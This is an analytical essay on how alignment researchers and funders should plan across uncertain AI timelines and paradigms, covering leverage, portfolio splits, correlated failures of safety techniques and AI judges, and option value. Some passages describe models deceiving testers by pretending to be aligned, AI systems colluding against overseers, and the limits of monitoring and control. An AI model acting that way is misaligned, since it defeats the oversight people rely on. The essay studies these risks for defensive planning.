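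But "more than 10%" was a modest claim, so getting it right doesn't show that anyone can predict AI development precisely. People also still disagree about whether getting from here to very powerful AI will require a new idea.

### What it costs not to know the details

Christiano considered an extreme case in which researchers need a completely different alignment method for each possible design of AI, and don't know which design will win. Even then, he argued, knowing the answer beforehand would speed up their work by at most

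1 / (probability of the likeliest design).

If the most likely design has a 50% chance, researchers can focus on that one alone, and each hour has a 50% chance of being useful. If they knew the design, every hour would be useful, so they would get at most twice as much from their time. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and that there were not many of these.

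This bound applies to the expected value of an hour's work, but not to the hours of work needed to be ready whatever happens. Suppose there are two possible designs, with chances of 90% and 10%, each needs 1,000 hours of work, and none of the work is useful for both. According to the bound, knowing which design was coming would make an hour at most 1.11 times as valuable. But researchers who must be ready for either design need 2,000 hours, twice as many as if they knew which was coming.

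Preparation takes fewer hours when the methods share work. If half of each method's work also serves the other, the total is 1,500 hours. Preparing for more designs takes longer. Ten equally demanding designs with nothing in common would take 10,000 hours, even if nine of them were very unlikely.

The right calculation depends on whether people can recover from being unprepared. If they can, the average value of an hour of work is a sensible guide. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a plan that leaves them with no usable method 10% of the time may be unacceptable, even though it has the highest average value per hour.

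The bound also leaves out a separate benefit of waiting for the real system. Researchers could then experiment on it, which Christiano acknowledged might let them work several times more efficiently. There can also be more possibilities than there seem to be, because a method can depend on assumptions nobody has noticed, as safety training did before diffusion models.

### Where effort changes the outcome most

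Sometimes a less likely scenario is better to work on than the most likely one. More research changes little in a scenario that people will probably survive, or probably won't survive, whatever researchers do. A project that doubles the odds of a good outcome would raise a 50% chance to about 67%, but it would raise a 1% chance only to about 2% and a 98% chance only to about 99%.

Now suppose an easy scenario is 70% likely and people have a 98% chance of success in it, while a harder scenario is 25% likely and people have a 50% chance. If the project works only in the easy scenario, it raises the chance of success there by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.7 × 1, or 0.7 points, to the overall chance. If it works only in the harder scenario, it raises the chance there by 17 points, which adds 0.25 × 17, or about 4 points, overall. The less likely scenario is therefore the better target by a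 factor of about six.

This effect of effort within a scenario is called leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares the leverage of three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, it multiplies two quantities:

reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if no takeover happens.

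People often consider only the first, which favours early dates because fewer others will have had time to work on the problem. But a world that avoids an AI takeover can still go badly, for example if a handful of people seize power. The two authors both estimated that the future would be worth more if automation came by 2035 than by 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. Assuming the two dates are equally likely, someone should therefore favour the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the takeover risk there by at least that much more.

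The authors thought researchers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. They advised funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, because finding good uses for a lot of money takes time. They also said repeating the exercise on another day could easily favor a different date, so the method of comparison is more useful than the figures.

Leverage can also count against working on the current paradigm. Forethought points out that today's approach may be unusually safe because of what models learn about human values in pre-training. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be much harder to align. A shift to such systems might deserve attention even if it is unlikely. But it is hard to do useful work now on a system nobody can describe, which reduces the leverage.

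In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning for a single date. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. It implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

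Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that specialists in AI risk may already be doing too much. His example is his own decision about whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes sooner. That reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. Since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, a loss of that size will often not change which option is best.

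A reader of *Broad timelines* agreed with much of this but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. They put the chance that AI research is fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. They argued that it is easier to design a method for a world that has changed less, and that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes later, more so than work aimed at a late date does if AI comes early. Bets on early AI have a higher r in the break-even rule.

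Another reader doubted that such bets do little harm if they are wrong. In this reader's view, AI companies argue that safety-minded people should be at the front of the field because powerful AI may come soon, and these companies then speed up the whole field. If that is right, the bet makes its own scenario more likely and leaves people worse off in the others. The simple rule would leave out this harm because it counts only successes and failures.

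### Planning inside a convenient assumption

People who give extra weight to a scenario can easily forget that it might not happen. Yudkowsky warned against this in an April 2022 essay that urged people who expect humanity to lose to "die with dignity", meaning that they should keep improving the odds without fooling themselves. He imagined someone with a clever plan who says that if the plan can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it will.

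Yudkowsky thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they assume for the same reason that it is false, and the world they are planning for becomes less and less likely. If there were ever a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, people could use it only once. He also expected plans in this field to work less often than they seem likely to on paper, and thought that people who dismiss objections in this way tend to produce harmful plans.

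His alternative was to keep planning for the world as it appears to be. If something unexpectedly goes well, people who planned for an imaginary world will have prepared for a different piece of luck, so only those who kept their resources and judgement will be able to use the opportunity.

The break-even rule shows how quickly assumptions add up, because p is the probability that everything the method needs is true at once. Imagine a method that requires readable reasoning, a slow takeoff and a developer with a comfortable lead. If each has a 60% chance and they are independent, all three hold with probability

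0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

Each assumption has a probability well above the 27% threshold, but the probability that all of them hold is below it. That combined probability is higher if the assumptions tend to hold together.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies that some conditioning is unavoidable. In the card game Magic, a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win, and a good player plans for one of them even if it is unlikely. The essay agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should assume an unlikely scheme will work. But it argues that any successful plan for AI will probably need several things to go right, so a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will be ready in time.

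Readers objected that a card player can list every out, while people who work on AI can't, so someone who plays for the few outs they have thought of may spoil others they never noticed. One reader added that if an out is just the next few turns going less badly than expected, a player does better by making generally good moves than by gambling on one card.

Both sides can be right about different assumptions. Suppose no alignment method will help unless developers are willing to delay a release by a few weeks. The chance that they are willing reduces the value of every method by the same proportion, so researchers can assume it when choosing between a specific method and a general one. If only one method depends on an assumption, researchers have to multiply that method's value by the probability that the assumption holds. The leverage calculations are legitimate for the same reason, since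 they multiply the benefit in a scenario by the scenario's probability rather than assuming the scenario will happen.

### Google DeepMind's case that the paradigm will last

The most detailed published argument for a high p comes from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They assume that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. They want an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that developers could put in place quickly if powerful AI arrived unexpectedly early, and such measures have to fit how developers train AI now.

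Two things could prove the assumption wrong. The paradigm could stall before AI becomes dangerous, or another could replace it. Shah and colleagues offer three claims against a stall:

- Growth in computation and data, together with better algorithms, has driven most past progress.
- All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030.
- That growth will probably continue to produce more capable AI.

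The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use or solar power grew at their peaks. Shah and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis, which found that limits on power, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network would still allow a training run in 2030 with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. They are more confident about past growth than about what future growth will achieve.

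Three further claims concern a replacement:

- The current paradigm has a head start in money and trained people.
- As long as it keeps delivering, companies have less reason to pay for research on alternatives.
- No mature alternative shows similar promise.

These are mainly claims about incentives, and one of the incentives could reverse. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if training keeps getting more expensive, companies will have more reason to look for a cheaper approach. They also say their argument is not decisive, because science has seen many paradigm shifts.

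The two ways of being wrong have different consequences. If the paradigm stalls, much of the research loses relevance, but the danger also recedes because AI stops improving. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate", and Shah and colleagues would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

This difference affects which p to use. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the current paradigm leads to dangerous AI, a 25% chance that progress stalls, and a 15% chance that the field shifts to a dangerous new paradigm. If alignment methods hardly matter in a stall, researchers can leave that case out and use a p of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 80%. A forecaster may doubt the current paradigm because they expect a stall or because they expect a shift, but only an expected shift gives researchers much reason to prepare methods for a different paradigm.

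Shah and colleagues don't estimate how likely their paradigm is to last. Even a high probability would not apply to every method, because the paradigm is very broad. Their examples of what falls outside it are AI that makes little use of learning and digital copies of human brains. If the paradigm has a 90% chance of lasting, and written reasoning has a 50% chance of surviving within it, then p is 45% for a method that relies on written reasoning.

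### Surveys and the passage of time

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers. The technology site TechSpot reported that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would produce AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies.

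The figure is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how confident they were, so it doesn't imply a 24% chance that the paradigm will last. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance would call success unlikely, but 30% is still above the threshold in the example. The question was also about scaling alone, whereas Shah and colleagues include new algorithms in the paradigm, so a researcher could agree with both the survey's majority and Google DeepMind. The survey is nearly two years old, and the models that have advanced most since then still learn by prediction and reinforcement learning.

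Sarma and colleagues say that whether existing approaches are sufficient is "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasts of human-level AI. One camp they describe expects more computation and small improvements to produce human-level AI, perhaps by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another camp thinks today's neural networks are a sound foundation but need something more. Some of its members expect better architectures to provide it in the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect that it will require a more radical departure and take longer.

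Yann LeCun, for example, argues that models that generate text one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. He proposes a system that learns abstract representations by observing the world and doesn't generate text. It would still learn from data, so it might not count as a new paradigm under Google DeepMind's definition, but it could make chain-of-thought monitoring impossible because there would be no text to monitor.

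Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect the resulting models to do better on benchmarks, so the test between them is whether the models also become reliable on unfamiliar problems and on long tasks with many steps. Some sceptics go further and claim that current systems can't invent the architecture that would replace them. If these sceptics are wrong, AI could bring about a paradigm shift faster than people would.

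Timelines also affect p, because a later arrival leaves more time for the technology to change. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models or transformers, and he expects major changes in the core technology again by 2035. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a shift that makes a particular method useless. The method then has an 81% chance of still being useful in 2030, four years from now, but only a 34% chance in 2047. If the yearly chance is 10%, the figures are 66% and 11%.

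In the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier gave 2060. If the paradigm has a 10% chance of shifting each year, the chance that it still holds stays above the 27% threshold for about twelve years. Two people could therefore agree about how stable the paradigm is and still disagree about the bet, because one expects powerful AI in 2030 and the other in 2047.

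## When should effort be spread over several scenarios?

The break-even rule treats the choice as all or nothing, but a funder or a large laboratory can pay for several methods at once. People call this a portfolio, a word they use in two ways. It can mean a set of bets on rival scenarios, such as one method for AI that reasons in readable text and another for AI that doesn't, where only one is likely to be needed. It can also mean a set of layers, where developers apply several methods to the same system so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm.

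A laboratory can have many layers of safeguards and still rely on a single scenario, for example if every layer works only when the models write their reasoning down.

### Dividing a budget between two scenarios

Suppose scenario A has probability p, scenario B has probability 1 − p, and each needs its own method. Suppose also that a method's chance of working is the square root of its share of the budget. The first quarter of the budget then buys a 50% chance of success, and the other three quarters buy the remaining 50%. If A's method gets a share x, the overall chance of success is

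p × √x + (1 − p) × √(1 − x).

This is highest when a little more money would do equally well in either place, which happens at

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

If p is 70%, the best share of the budget for A is about 84%, which gives an overall chance of success of 76.2%. Spending the whole budget on A gives 70%. Moving 16% of the budget to B lowers the chance of success in A by 8 percentage points but raises the chance in B from zero to 39%.

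| Probability of A | Best share for A | Chance of success with the best split | Chance of success with everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 69% | 0.721 | 0.600 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.762 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.906 | 0.900 |

The best split is more lopsided than the probabilities. At 90%, spreading hardly helps.

In this example, the case for spreading effort comes entirely from diminishing returns. If a method's chance of success were proportional to its funding, money would always do more good in the likelier scenario, and the best plan would be to put everything there despite the uncertainty. Investors also diversify to avoid large swings in their wealth, but that reason doesn't apply here because the only outcomes are success and failure. The faster returns diminish, the more evenly effort should be spread. With a fourth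 root in place of the square root, the best share for A falls from 84% to 76%.

Spreading can also lose. Suppose the programme for A is already running, while the programme for B has to hire people and build tools before it produces anything. If this start-up cost uses up a fraction c of the budget, the best split at p = 70% gives a chance of

√(1 − c) × 0.762.

With a start-up cost of 10% of the budget, the result is 0.723, still better than 0.700. With a cost of 20%, it is 0.681, so the funder does better without B. The two plans break even at about 15.5%. For a funder with ten times the money, the same start-up cost is a tenth of that share of the budget, so spreading suits large funders better than small ones.

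A spread of specific methods is also an alternative to a general method. With several scenarios, the best split succeeds with probability

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

which is 71% for two equally likely scenarios and 32% for ten. If a general method would use the same budget, it has to be very reliable to beat specific methods when there are two scenarios to prepare for, but much less so when there are ten.

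### Assumptions that nobody else covers

The square root is steepest near zero, so a small first investment in an empty area does far more than the same amount added to a crowded one. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) had already made a similar, informal argument that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI, even though some of the work will turn out to be useless.

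Her main example was how similar future systems will be to present ones. Researchers who expect them to be similar have good reason to run experiments on today's systems, while those who don't will lean towards theory or towards working out which other designs would be safe. She added that experiments on current systems might teach general lessons even if future systems are different.

Krakovna called MIRI's work somewhat controversial but thought it quite useful, because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also listed some assumptions that few people were working on, including that future systems will be only moderately similar to current ones, and that developers will build general AI from many separately trained parts, which could check one another. She wanted grantmakers to keep bringing in people with different backgrounds, and mentioned a lottery among proposals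 that pass a quality filter, which would stop a panel's shared tastes from deciding every grant.

This argument depends on the assumptions being reasonable, since many assumptions are unexplored because nobody finds them likely. A lack of research is a reason to look at an assumption, but a funder still has to estimate how likely it is and what it would cost to start work on it.

Researchers also can't plan for an assumption until somebody has thought of it. Krakovna's list, published two months after Google researchers introduced the transformer, doesn't include language models. She did discuss learning from human feedback, which soon became very important, as one of two ways to tell a system what people want.

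### Anthropic's three scenarios

A single laboratory can also plan for several scenarios. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities by how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as learning from human feedback are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

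The company planned a different role for itself in each scenario. If alignment is easy, its research would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and it might turn to helping policymakers with social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If alignment is practically impossible, it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn of the danger, so that governments and others can stop dangerous development.

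Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate of the three scenarios because research is most likely to change the outcome there, which is the argument from leverage. The essay gives no probabilities for the scenarios and no breakdown of staff or money among them.

Some of the planned research would be useful in all three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, better ways to measure how safe a system is would confirm that models are safe, and in the intermediate one they would catch dangerous models. In the pessimistic scenario, they would help convince other people that the problem is real. Failed attempts to make a system safe would also be informative in the pessimistic scenario.

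Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on reverse-engineering neural networks to fill a gap left by other research. It expected that its training methods might one day produce models that pass even very hard behavioural tests. A model could pass because it is aligned or because it is deceiving its testers. These are close to the best and worst cases, and Anthropic could hardly tell them apart with other methods.

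The essay covers almost every level of difficulty but only a narrow range of AI systems. It argues that much safety research needs large models of the current kind, and that methods like debate work only on them. If a very different kind of system arrived first, the value of most of these projects would depend on how well their results transfer to it.

The essay was still on the company's website in July 2026, with no note of a revision. Since it came out, two of the company's senior researchers have written about how the evidence has changed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which Evan Hubinger adapted from an internal document, uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah. On this scale, alignment could be as easy as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo Moon programme, or as hard as the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty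 well aligned, but he says this is little evidence against the Apollo level of difficulty, because people can still check what these models do.

Hubinger revised some of his estimates. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training alone would produce catastrophic misalignment if developers scaled it up enough, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. His largest worry was long reinforcement learning on tasks that reward a model for gaining influence in the world, such as running a business. He had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to test whether it would be.

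Jan Leike was more hopeful a few months later. The subtitle of *Alignment is not solved* (2026) adds that it "increasingly looks solvable".

Neither article withdraws the 2023 plan or officially replaces it. Both men expect further work to matter, so they disagree mostly about how much weight the harder scenarios deserve. Hubinger's list of priorities also mixes the two kinds of portfolio. It includes research for the hard cases as well as control, which means making it difficult for a misaligned model to do damage. He describes control as a second layer of defence in case the other research isn't finished in time.

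### Several layers on one system

Engineers who work on dangerous technology rarely rely on a single safeguard. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up, so that every safeguard fails together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how often alignment techniques would fail together.

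They begin with some arithmetic. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together with probability

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one technique fails they all do, the probability is 0.1. Nine of the ten layers then add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness can make it much more likely that every technique fails at once. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, but in one case in a hundred a single cause defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is about 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than if the techniques failed independently. For techniques built around language models, a change of paradigm could be such a cause.

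Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay the safety tax.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
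- Emergent misalignment: narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

Learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with a model guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will do better than its supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them, much like steering.

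| Technique | Failure modes in the table by Dung and Mai | Marked as unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | – |
| Learning from AI feedback | All except cost | – |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | All except cost | – |
| Debate | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
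| Representation engineering | Deception, generalisation | – |
| Scientist AI | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | Cost, generalisation | – |

The three techniques that learn from feedback take little effort to apply, but they share almost all their failure modes. They change the same kind of pre-trained network in similar ways, and they all need someone or something that can recognise a good answer. Human feedback avoids collusion only because it involves no second AI. Combining the three therefore gives a developer much less protection than combining three techniques that fail independently.

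Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In the table, the only failure mode they definitely share is generalisation. Debate could expose a deceptive model that had fooled representation engineering, and representation engineering doesn't need a human judge to follow a superhuman argument. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on whether the two work together. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into the training of a leading general-purpose model.

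Dung and Mai's table, text and discussion don't always agree. The table lists only two failure modes for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would bring the total to four. They recommend iterated amplification and Scientist AI for having the fewest failure modes. Yet representation engineering also has only two in the table, and it would have fewer than iterated amplification if the text is right.

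Their discussion then makes representation engineering look better than it should, because it mentions deception as a weakness of the technique but omits generalisation, which both the table and the text list as one. The text also counts capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. These discrepancies remain in the conference version that Dung and Mai published in 2026.

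Counting failure modes is also only a rough guide to risk. A technique with one very likely failure mode can be worse than a technique with five unlikely ones, and the table has no probabilities. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out safety tests and the monitoring of finished systems, which developers would normally add as further layers.

The bigger practical problem is that the most independent techniques are the hardest to combine. Developers can easily apply feedback methods and representation engineering to a model trained in the usual way. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training. Until someone makes these methods compatible with ordinary models, they will help only if AI is built differently, and developers can't count them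 as extra layers of protection. Dung and Mai do see some value in keeping such methods in reserve.

### How often do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Ten independent layers and ten identical ones are hypothetical extremes. Researchers have measured real cases between them, mostly involving AI models that check other models' work.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two checkers. If the first wrongly accepts a false claim with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, both accept it with probability

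p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent.

Dung and Mai advise that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from other techniques. To see why, suppose a developer has a checker that misses 10% of problems and wants to add another. One candidate misses only 5%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first checker, so 3.8% of problems would get past both. A second candidate misses 20%, but its errors are independent of the first checker's, so only 2% would get past both.

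In practice it is hard to find a checker that independent. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type of probe, the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. But two models from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims on average, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another type of probe, the share was higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

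That share varied much more from pair to pair, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore have gained more by choosing accurate checkers than by choosing checkers from different families. Using probes that read activations, instead of relying on written answers, also reduced shared mistakes from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

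Larger panels run into the same limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For ten judges, the formula gives about 3.5. Adding more judges of this kind never raises the result above 1/ρ, or about five.

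Better models did worse on this measure. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. More independence helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

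This problem is probably getting worse, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate, and also when they have the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as capabilities grow, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to change this.

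That result makes sense because Mamba's simpler features closely match those of a transformer trained on the same text. Similarity between models lets researchers transfer methods between them, but it also makes the models less independent and therefore poor checks on each other.

People's mistakes are also correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

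All these measurements compare checkers of broadly the same kind. Nobody seems to have measured how often, say, training from feedback and an interpretability tool fail on the same dangerous model. Dung and Mai's table is an informed guess at the answer.

### What is best for a field and for one researcher

A field can be well balanced even if nobody in it is. In the example with square-root returns, the value of one more hour of work on a scenario is proportional to

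probability of the scenario / √(share of the field already working on it).

If scenario A is 70% likely and 95% of the field works on it, an extra hour on scenario B is worth almost 1.9 times as much as an extra hour on A. A researcher who could do either should therefore work on B full-time, even though B will probably not happen. If only 70% of the field worked on A, the same researcher should work on A. One person's hours are too few to change the balance, so it seldom makes sense for them to split their time in the proportions that suit the field.

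Skill can outweigh this. Someone who is twice as productive on A as on B should stay with A even when 95% of the field already works on it.

Researchers who all reason the same way can still produce a bad result. If they agree that A is 70% likely and each works on the likelier scenario, nobody prepares for B, and the field's chance of success is 0.700 when it could have been 0.762. If every small team instead gives 16% of its time to B, many may never finish the groundwork B requires. It is better for about 84% of teams to work only on A and 16% only on B, but someone then has to coordinate the teams, or they have to track what the others are doing.

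Disagreement among researchers spreads some of the effort without any planning. If 30% of equally productive researchers think B is the likelier scenario, and everyone works on the scenario they think is likelier, the field splits 70 to 30 and its chance of success is 0.750, which is most of the possible gain from spreading effort. The field would lose that gain if everyone deferred to the same few experts.

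Competition also limits which mix of methods a company can choose. Dung and Mai doubt that companies will accept the safety tax of Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because doing so could put them behind their competitors. They think publicly funded projects are better placed to try these methods, if they have enough resources. Companies are well placed to test debate, since they already have the models and the training infrastructure. A company's portfolio will therefore tend to favour the current paradigm, even if the company sincerely wants to cover many scenarios. Funders who want a balanced field have to fund the work that companies are not doing.

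### How people and money are divided now

There seems to be no reliable count of the people or money devoted to each scenario. The most promising attempt is a project for MATS, an AI safety research programme, described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). Its author spent several weeks in spring 2026 estimating the staff and spending of every organisation in the field, almost entirely from public information. Counting is complicated because some people hold posts at several organisations, and some organisations work on AI safety only part of the time. MATS was expected to publish the results later that year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps the field's research agendas, but its authors spent only about two hours on each entry.

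Published papers give a rough idea of how research effort is divided. One recent classification used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest group with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, had 164. The theory of agents had 27, about 1.2% of the safety papers.

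A 2025 estimate of staff numbers shows a similar imbalance. It counted about 600 people working full-time on technical safety, including eight at active organisations devoted to the theory of agents and one working on AI that resembles the human brain. These figures are rough. The estimate gave one organisation 10 technical staff, but a member of that organisation said it had about 18. Counts of conference papers also miss most reports and essays, which theorists often prefer.

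The square-root example suggests that a 1.2% share of the budget is not necessarily neglect, since that is the right amount there for a scenario with about a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the theory of agents has a 30% chance of being what matters would give it about 16%. Both figures assume that the field's other work is equally hard and that there is no start-up cost.

The labels are also topics, which don't correspond closely to scenarios. Two interpretability papers might make opposite assumptions about whether future models will be transformers. To measure how well the field covers different scenarios, somebody would have to read the papers and record which assumptions each method depends on.

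Funding appears to be more concentrated than research topics. In the same classification, 120 safety papers credited the funder Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder. Papers don't always name their funders, and companies pay for much of their own research. Still, if one organisation supplies most of the grants, its view of which assumptions are reasonable strongly influences which ones researchers cover.

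## What can be left until the course of AI progress is clearer?

A funder who spreads money over several scenarios still commits it before anyone knows which scenario will occur. Sometimes it is better to wait until the scenario is clearer and then build only the method that fits it. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Dams and factories

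In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop wild land. If people flood a valley for a dam, they can't get the valley back, but if they leave it alone, they can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, comparing today's average estimates of the costs and benefits makes the dam look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on what they learn. This is true even for people who don't mind taking risks.

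Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a numerical example in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now earns an average of

2,200 − 1,600 = $600

in today's money. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it earns

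0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 ≈ $773.

Waiting is worth $173 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales, because it never builds the factory in the bad case.

Years spent on an alignment method are as hard to recover as money spent on a factory. But the firm knows it will see the new price in a year and can still build then, while alignment researchers can't count on either. Waiting helps them only if some sign shows which scenario they are in, early enough for them to develop the method before it is needed. The delay must also do little harm. It might do a lot if the method would also have protected people from today's systems, or if nobody trains the specialists needed for later work.

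### How likely must a timely warning be?

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. A team that starts now on a method for one of them succeeds with probability 0.6 if it chose the right scenario and 0.05 if it didn't, so its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325.

A team that waits can build the right method in either scenario, but it has to hurry, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 if the warning comes in time and fails if it doesn't. If w is the probability of a timely warning, waiting is better when

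0.5 × w > 0.325,

which means w has to be above 65%.

| Change from the starting numbers | Timely warning must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The team's preferred scenario is 70% likely | 87% |
| The team's preferred scenario is 80% likely | 98% |
| Late work succeeds 60% of the time | 54% |
| Late work succeeds 40% of the time | 81% |
| The early method works 20% of the time in the wrong scenario | 80% |
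| Late work still has a 10% chance if the warning is late | 56% |

Waiting is most attractive when people know little about which scenario to expect. Once one scenario is 80% likely, there is almost no reason to wait, because there is little left to learn about which one will happen.

The lead time determines how likely a warning is to be timely. Suppose the warning could come at any point in the last 24 months before people need the method, with every moment equally likely. A method that takes L months is then ready in time with probability

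1 − L/24.

The chance that a method will be ready in time is above 65% only if L, the time it takes to build, is less than 8.4 months. A method that takes six months can wait, since it has a 75% chance of being ready, but one that takes twelve months has only a 50% chance.

A team can do part of the work now and leave the rest until later. Suppose half of the twelve months' work is the same in both scenarios. If the team does that half now, the remaining lead time is six months and the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. That is better than betting on one scenario now (32.5%) or leaving all the work until later (25%).

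### What Google DeepMind defers

Google DeepMind uses a policy of this kind. For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing it in stages, watching for harm and responding. They note that precautions taken too early can backfire, and that deregulating airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. They think watching and responding is inadequate for severe harms. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation because they couldn't wait and see.

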